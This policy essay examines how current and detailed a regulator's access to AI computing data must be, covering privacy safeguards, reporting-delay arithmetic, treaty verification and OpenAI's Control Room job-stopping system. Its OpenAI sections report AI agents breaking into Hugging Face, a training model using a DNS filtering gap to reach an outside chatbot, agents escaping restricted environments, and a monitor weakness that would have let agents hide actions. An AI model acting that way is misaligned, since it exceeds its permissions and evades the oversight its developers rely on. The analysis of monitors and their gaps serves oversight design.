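A regulator with live data on every large cluster would be an attractive target for hackers. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the SEC's system for company filings. According to the SEC's complaint, traders used stolen earnings announcements to make at least $4.1 million. Traders in chip companies' shares could profit from live computing data in the same way, and a hostile state could use the data to choose which data centres to attack.

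Officials may also find new uses for existing data. Google collected location history for its users and its own products, but in 2016 it received its first warrant for data on all phones in an area. It received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Similarly, a government in a dispute with an AI company could use live data to see when interrupting a training run would cost the company the most.

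### Is chip regulation a surveillance state?

Some critics made a broader version of this charge against *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, calling it an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". The plan would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections. Data centres that train AI would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove which code they were running. Eventually either the United States or China could halt the chips remotely.

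In a reply on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander (2026) compares these rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies already register and submit to inspections, and most people hardly notice. He expects chip rules to create a lot of paperwork for a few large companies and raise prices slightly. The rules would apply to chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000, and would not cover an ordinary laptop or phone.

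The comparison works well for factories, sales and the location of chips, because these involve physical goods held by a limited number of companies, and a regulator can inspect them without learning what anyone writes or thinks. Alexander also notes that the largest successful training run on scattered hardware has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of leading models, so there is little reason to monitor home computers now.

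The comparison with drug regulation works less well for how chips are used. Someone who verifies code may see a company's most valuable work and, on a shared cloud, perhaps its customers' data as well, whereas a drug inspector counts pills. A regulator might also be able to disable chips remotely after a sale, which no drug regulator can do with medicine. A system that could halt chips would be more dangerous if hacked than one that only stored records.

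The medicine rules involve a good deal of surveillance. As Alexander says, pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. In Whalen v. Roe (1977), the Supreme Court allowed New York to keep a central file of patients who took certain drugs, but noted that the state ran the computer offline, destroyed the prescription forms after five years, and made it a crime to disclose patients' identities. Ordinary regulation can therefore include sensitive databases, which is a reason to examine such safeguards rather than dismiss the worry about privacy.

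Coverage could also expand. Plan A suggests that if world production of consumer hardware were on track to double, governments might have to limit it or redesign the chips so they could not train AI. Alexander puts that point in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. He also concedes that the plan's ban on training new openly available models after 2030 is a real loss of freedom. It seems exaggerated to call a register of large data centres a surveillance state, but the charge becomes more plausible as the rules extend to smaller machines and to the content of the work.

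### What each safeguard protects

Safeguards on a regulator's data address different dangers, so a strong safeguard against hackers may do little against a curious official.

| Safeguard | Protects best against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting less data | Theft, and later inferences from small details | The regulator may lack a detail it turns out to need |
| Keeping data with the provider | A single breach that exposes the whole industry | The provider may alter or lose the records |
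| Logging every query | Misuse by officials with valid access | The log shows misuse only afterwards and does not stop theft |
| Warrants above a set level of detail | Searches without good reason | Judges take time and may not understand the technology |
| Deletion dates | Theft or reanalysis of old data | Evidence may be gone when an inquiry starts |

Collecting less data is the most dependable protection, because nobody can steal from the regulator what it doesn't hold. It may also help politically. Rahman and Tajdari expect governments to adopt monitoring more readily if it preserves law-abiding companies' privacy.

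Keeping data out of a central store can stop authorities from obtaining it in bulk. In July 2025 Google moved location history to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer warrants for data on all phones in an area. A regulator would need cloud records to stay more accessible than that, so the law would have to require providers to keep them and produce them on request.

Leaving records with the operator is risky when the operator is also the suspect, as in an AI company's own data centre. If the operator sent the regulator a hash of the records each day, the regulator could detect later changes. The operator would have to add a long secret random number to the records before hashing them, because otherwise anyone with the hash could try every plausible chip-hour total until one matched.

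The warrant in Chatrie is a useful model for releasing data in stages. Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 users, then more detail on nine, and finally the names of three. A regulator of computing power could start with anonymous totals for accounts above a certain size, then request daily usage and network layouts for the few that might be running one large job. It would need a judge's approval before it saw code, training data or model weights.

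The case also shows why someone other than the investigator should approve each stage. Police at first asked for the additional data on all 19 users and narrowed the request only because Google insisted. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the warrant let officers decide for themselves whose data to examine more closely. A cloud provider might resist an excessive request as Google did, but it would have less reason to if the customer were a competitor.

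The log of a regulator's queries needs an independent keeper, because the regulator could edit a log it kept itself. Showing the log to providers immediately would let them check what officials had looked at, but an AI company with its own data centre would also learn that it was under investigation. An outside auditor could hold the log and release it after the inquiry.

The regulator and the operator can delete records at different times. If the operator has to keep the full records for several years, the regulator can delete its working copies within months and keep only the hashes. The regulator could still check an old training run, and a thief who broke into its systems would find little about past projects.

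## How current and how detailed does a regulator's access need to be?

A regulator can make most of its decisions with data that is a day or even a month old. A few decisions must be made within minutes, but whoever can stop the chips makes those, and they require very little data. Investigators and treaty inspectors need far more detail, but they can usually wait for it.

### Six decisions and their deadlines

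| Purpose | Decision | Latest useful moment | Least detailed data that would do | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registering a large training run | Which safety duties apply | Before the run starts | Planned operations, chips, site and dates | The developer by filing, the regulator by setting conditions |
| Refusing barred customers | Whether a customer may rent chips | Before the first login, and whenever the list of barred names changes | Legal name and ultimate owners | The provider |
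| Stopping a run in progress | Whether to order a halt | Early enough for the order to take effect before the limit | Running total and current chip count for one account | The provider or the data centre's owner |
| Responding to an incident | Whether to isolate systems, warn victims or restrict a model | Minutes for the operator, hours for the regulator | What happened, and which systems and model it involved | The operator first, then the regulator |
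| Reconstructing events | Who was responsible | Before anyone deletes the records | Full logs of the jobs concerned | Investigators and courts |
| Verifying a treaty | Whether the other state is complying | Before a hidden run could finish | Signed totals, a chip register and random checks of jobs | The other state |

Live usage data don't help with registering training runs in advance, because they show only what the chips have already done. A developer plans a run of 10^26 operations well ahead of time, so it can give the regulator the size, site and dates before there is any usage to measure. Usage data become useful later, for finding runs that nobody registered.

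The urgent information about barred customers goes from the government to the provider. A provider that loaded the government's list once a week could keep serving a newly barred customer for seven days. A customer using 2,300 chips would get another 386,000 chip-hours in that time. The government doesn't need the provider's customer files in real time, since it can audit a sample of accounts later to see whether the provider checked them against the list.

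Some incidents happen too fast for any official to stop. Over a 100-gigabit link, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds, and only an automatic limit on outgoing data would prevent it. The regulator acts afterwards, for instance by warning other companies that have the same weakness. It needs to know within hours which organisations the incident affected, but not what every chip was doing. Many organisations may need a warning. OpenAI has told more than 100 about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

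Reconstructing an incident needs the most detail and the least speed. After the flash crash of 2010, US regulators had to combine trading records kept in different formats, and getting those records within a second would not have made that easier. An investigator of an AI incident would likewise gain more from logs that use the same job and model identifiers throughout, and that the operator couldn't have altered without detection, than from faster access.

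### How much computation fits into the delay?

For rules based on a threshold, arithmetic gives the answer. The share of the threshold that a customer can use up before a report arrives is:

share = S × d / T

The fraction of a compute threshold that a cluster can complete before the regulator learns of it is Sd/T, where S is the cluster's speed in FLOP per second, d is the reporting delay in seconds and T is the threshold in FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. With daily reports, the regulator would therefore not yet know about computation equal to about 3.5% of a 10^26 FLOP threshold.

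| Delay | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.014% | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| One day | 0.35% | 3.5% | 35% |
| One week | 2.4% | 24% | 242% |
| 30 days | 10% | 104% | 1,037% |

For the EU's threshold of 10^25, every figure is ten times higher, and a million H100s would pass it in about seven hours.

The delay that matters runs from when the chips are used to when the regulator decides what to do, which is longer than the interval between reports. If a provider sends a summary of each day at 9 a.m. the next day, the oldest chip-hours in it are already 33 hours old. If the regulator then gives the customer five days to explain and takes two more to decide, the whole process lasts almost eight and a half days. A customer with 100,000 H100s could use 29% of the threshold in that time. A live feed would remove only the first 33 hours, so the customer could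 still use 24%. A regulator that wanted to act sooner could save more time by shortening its own procedure.

The regulator could also ask for an earlier warning. An alert at half the threshold leaves about 14 days before a run on 100,000 H100s reaches the threshold, which is enough for the inquiry just described. With a million H100s, it leaves 35 hours. An inquiry during a run on a cluster that large is probably too slow however fresh the data are, so the regulator would need advance notice or an automatic hold. For example, the provider could suspend an account at 80% of the threshold unless the regulator had confirmed the registration.

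After a run is stopped, the customer may also continue it elsewhere from a saved copy of the model. Halting a run on 100,000 chips a day earlier prevents computation equal to 3.5% of the threshold. Securing the saved copies would deny the customer everything computed so far, but the provider can do that only if the copies are still on its machines.

The same formula sets the deadline for treaty inspectors. A state that secretly switched 100,000 declared H100s to a forbidden run of 10^26 operations would need 29 days, so a monthly visit might come just too late. With a million chips it would need less than three days. The two sides could lengthen this time by capping cluster size and banning fast links between clusters. If the largest permitted cluster had 10,000 H100s, the same run would take 289 days, and a monthly report would reach the verifier with about nine-tenths of the work left.

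### The size of a raw feed

The most detailed live access would send the regulator every reading from every chip. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used nine readings a second. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 78 billion readings a day (9 × 100,000 × 86,400 seconds).

This is technically manageable. At four bytes a reading, the feed would produce about 311 gigabytes a day, not counting timestamps and chip numbers, and would need a connection of roughly 29 megabits a second. But covering the world's 16 million H100-equivalents would produce about 12 trillion readings a day, some 20 times what the US stock market's audit trail received on an average trading day in 2024.

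Interpreting the readings would be harder than storing them. If the regulator's software judged each 30-second window of a chip's readings separately, it would produce about 8.8 million false flags a day for a cluster of 100,000 chips that did no training, at the false-positive rate Rahman and Tajdari measured. Combining the windows would remove many of these, but the provider could do that on site and send only the result. The three-second detection delay in Kimpson's experiment doesn't require a feed either, since a sealed device next to the chip can run the monitor and transmit its alarms.

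For a compute threshold, the regulator could use far less data. An hourly running total for each large customer is only 24 numbers a day per customer, and a customer using 100,000 chips would get through only 0.14% of the 10^26 threshold between updates.

### Four designs for access

| Design | Cost | What it could miss | False alarms | Dependence on the provider's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
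| Periodic summaries | Low | Runs that start and end between reports | Few | High, though audits can check the totals |
| Queries on demand | Low until the regulator asks | Anything nobody thinks to ask about | Few | High, but lower if the operator has already deposited hashes |
| Provider monitoring with alerts | Low for usage totals, high for reading what models do | Whatever the provider's settings ignore | Many, but the provider can filter them | Very high |
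| Continuous feed | High | Unregistered chips and well-disguised work | Very many | Lower, but only if the provider can't forge the readings |

Periodic summaries are the cheapest design because the billing system already produces the totals. Their main weakness is that they can arrive too late, but an extra report whenever an account passes a set level of computing use would mostly fix this. Queries work well once the regulator has a reason for suspicion, such as a whistleblower's report or a mismatch between two summaries, but they seldom provide that reason themselves.

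When providers do the monitoring, the time-sensitive work falls to a party that can act on the results, as it does with exchanges under financial law. The computation required depends on what the provider monitors. Adding up chip-hours takes almost none, whereas OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models' actions and reasoning takes roughly 20% as much computation as the inference being monitored. A regulator that wanted to repeat such checks independently on 100,000 chips of inference would need about 20,000 chips of its own, which would cost $800 million at $40,000 each.

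A provider may not send the alerts it should. A regulator could test for this by renting chips under another name and running jobs that ought to trigger an alert. In a test of 20 such jobs, a provider that suppressed 15% of its alerts at random would have only a 4% chance of sending all 20. This method suits identity checks and small training jobs, but not an alert at half of 10^26 operations, because a realistic test would use about 35 million chip-hours. The tests would also miss a provider that suppressed alerts only for its most important customer.

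With a continuous feed, the provider can no longer choose which events to report, but it can still forge readings on machines it controls. If the regulator has a meter outside the provider's control, hourly totals from that meter may be enough.

For rented chips, alerts from the provider seem the best starting point, backed by regular totals of computing use and a right to query. The totals let the regulator notice when an alert is missing. The case for live access is stronger for the few clusters large enough to cross a threshold within days, but only for access to totals.

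### How OpenAI stops a job

OpenAI built a fast internal control after its AI agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, along with new monitoring rules. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

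In September the procedure failed at the last step. A model in training used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address directory, to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. But the run did not stop automatically, and NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI admitting that this led to confusion about whether it should have. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

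OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October and used the time to set teams of AI agents to work on its defences. The Tribune reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed. It now trains its leading models without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

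The new stopping system, called Control Room, followed on 9 November. Each research job requests an identification number from Control Room when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model on the chips, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. A monitor or researcher can stop a job by sending the job's number to Control Room, and every engine then rejects the job's requests. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that OpenAI put the control in the engines because researchers constantly change the code of individual jobs, while the engines use a few uniform code paths. If Control Room fails, the engines reject all requests.

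The last output can come up to 35 seconds after the order. This delay occurs because the engines briefly store recent permissions to handle the volume of requests, and OpenAI is working to reduce it to zero.

This speed hardly matters for a compute threshold. In 35 seconds, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 0.0014% of 10^26 operations, and in the two and a half hours that passed in September they would have performed 0.36%. But two and a half hours is a very long time for an agent to be attacking someone else's computers. The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, however, and the delay in September came mainly from the missing automatic stop and the confusion that followed. Control Room would have saved those hours only if the monitor had triggered the halt automatically or the staff had known to order it.

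The method also has a limit that matters for training rules. Control Room blocks requests for model output, which reinforcement learning needs constantly. The earlier and usually larger stage of training, in which a model learns from existing text, makes no such requests, so a system built this way would probably not stop it. OpenAI may have other ways to do so.

### What would an outside authority need in order to rely on it?

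Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the 35-second figure. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the company has not published how often it has used the system or how many false alerts led to a stop. An authority that wanted to depend on Control Room, instead of building its own system, would first have to know that every engine uses it. OpenAI continuously sweeps for engines that don't. The authority could compare the list of engines with a register of the company's chips, since an engine that bypasses Control Room still has to run on some of those chips.

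The regulator would also have to test the delay, preferably without warning, by ordering a harmless job to stop. A power meter might be the wrong instrument for this because, as CIOL points out, the job's process can keep running after Control Room has withdrawn its permission. The regulator would have to check whether the job was still receiving any model output.

The decision to issue the order needs as much attention as the mechanism for carrying it out. An authority would want a record of each alert, when someone read it, what that person decided and when the output stopped. It could inspect this record every few months, or immediately after an incident, provided the company had deposited hashes of it in the meantime. For September's run, the record would show an 18-minute response followed by a gap of two and a half hours, which is the information a supervisor would need to demand a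 clearer rule.

Control Room already holds a summary that might suit a regulator. OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which models act as agents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, and says they can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A list of job numbers, each with its safety case and current status, would let a regulator see which work the company had approved without reading any code, though the regulator would still have to judge whether the arguments were good.

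METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A regulator could pay for a second test and require the company to allow it. OpenAI has announced support for two California bills that would help to create a system for such tests, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

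Deciding whether the authority should be able to give the order itself is harder. Direct access to Control Room would save a telephone call, but anyone who stole that access could halt the company's research, and an official could mistake a false alert for a real one. It seems safer to require the company to keep someone on duty who must carry out an order within a fixed time, such as 30 minutes. Neither arrangement would be fast enough to stop the theft of a model in 80 seconds.

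### Plan A and other demands for more access

*AI 2040: Plan A* asks for much more. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement presents the plan as a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The plan's chip rules include a public database of training runs and give either government the power to call a halt. These rules are meant to support what *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* calls a "trustless" deal, which neither side could break even if it wanted to.

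The database would not need to be especially current, because its purpose is to let everyone see who is training what, but using the halt power would require more current data. A government that suspected a hidden run on a million chips would have less than three days to find out whether it was right. If it halted the chips on a false alarm, it would shut down legitimate work on a huge scale, and the other government could do the same in return. Fear of retaliation might prevent rash use, but it might also deter a justified halt. Both sides would therefore benefit from fast checks that could clear up a false alarm before a halt, especially when the remedy is drastic.

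Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher, objects that a "cadre of elites" would decide which research to permit. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the proposed deal creates no global central planner. Regulators from both countries would ban extremely dangerous research directions, but companies would have to make their research fully transparent, so anyone could inspect the evidence behind a ban. This transparency is a real check on the regulators, but it discloses far more than the operation counts a compute rule needs, and rivals could read all of it.

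Others think Plan A does not go far enough. One commenter on the announcement would restrict the publication of AI research, because someone might discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. A regulator would miss this even with a perfect live view of the large data centres. Another commenter would focus mainly on limiting the supply of computing power, and guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years.

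*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training, track chips and verify their use, while keeping today's AI applications available. Stricter limits require faster reporting. With a limit of 10^24 operations, 100,000 H100s would reach it in about seven hours, so a daily report would arrive after the violation. Because the chips could still be used for inference, the verifier would also have to distinguish inference from training on very large fleets, where there is the least evidence that current classifiers work.

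### Arguments for narrower access

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is more cautious in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026). Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that would be worth having even if automating AI research turned out to be less dangerous than some fear. Their criteria include low cost and no new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. They want companies to publish more about how far AI is automating their research, but mostly by choice. They think legal duties to publish should cover risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the principles that models follow.

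The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. In that time, 100,000 H100s could perform about 10% of 10^26 operations, and a million could perform all of it. The deadline is reasonable for learning from an incident but would therefore be too slow for stopping a very large run. The bill wouldn't serve that purpose anyway, because its reports cover risks and incidents, not chip-hours.

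Fist and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up development of verification technology that would let parties who distrust each other make agreements. They are not certain that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, but argue that their preferred way of slowing it would be impossible without preparation. Preparing first is sensible because the strongest verification methods still exist mainly as designs. In the meantime, however, a regulator would have little information on computing power, and monthly totals from cloud providers would meet most of the same criteria at low cost.

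Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as, at the most basic level, an arms control deal. NIPP (2026), a US think tank on defence policy, thinks this model makes a "category error" by treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories and talent. It adds that China is behind in several critical areas and would gain from slowing everyone else down. This is a good reason why a government might refuse to sign such a deal, but a weaker argument against verification, since inspectors can count chips, which are among the inputs NIPP names.

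MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep talks between the two countries to a modest exchange of good technical practice on matters such as cybersecurity and AI reliability. The two sides would not negotiate limits or discuss export controls. Such an exchange needs no access to the other country's data centres, so it could begin long before anyone had solved the problems of secrecy and tampering. But it would not let either government check what the other's chips were doing.
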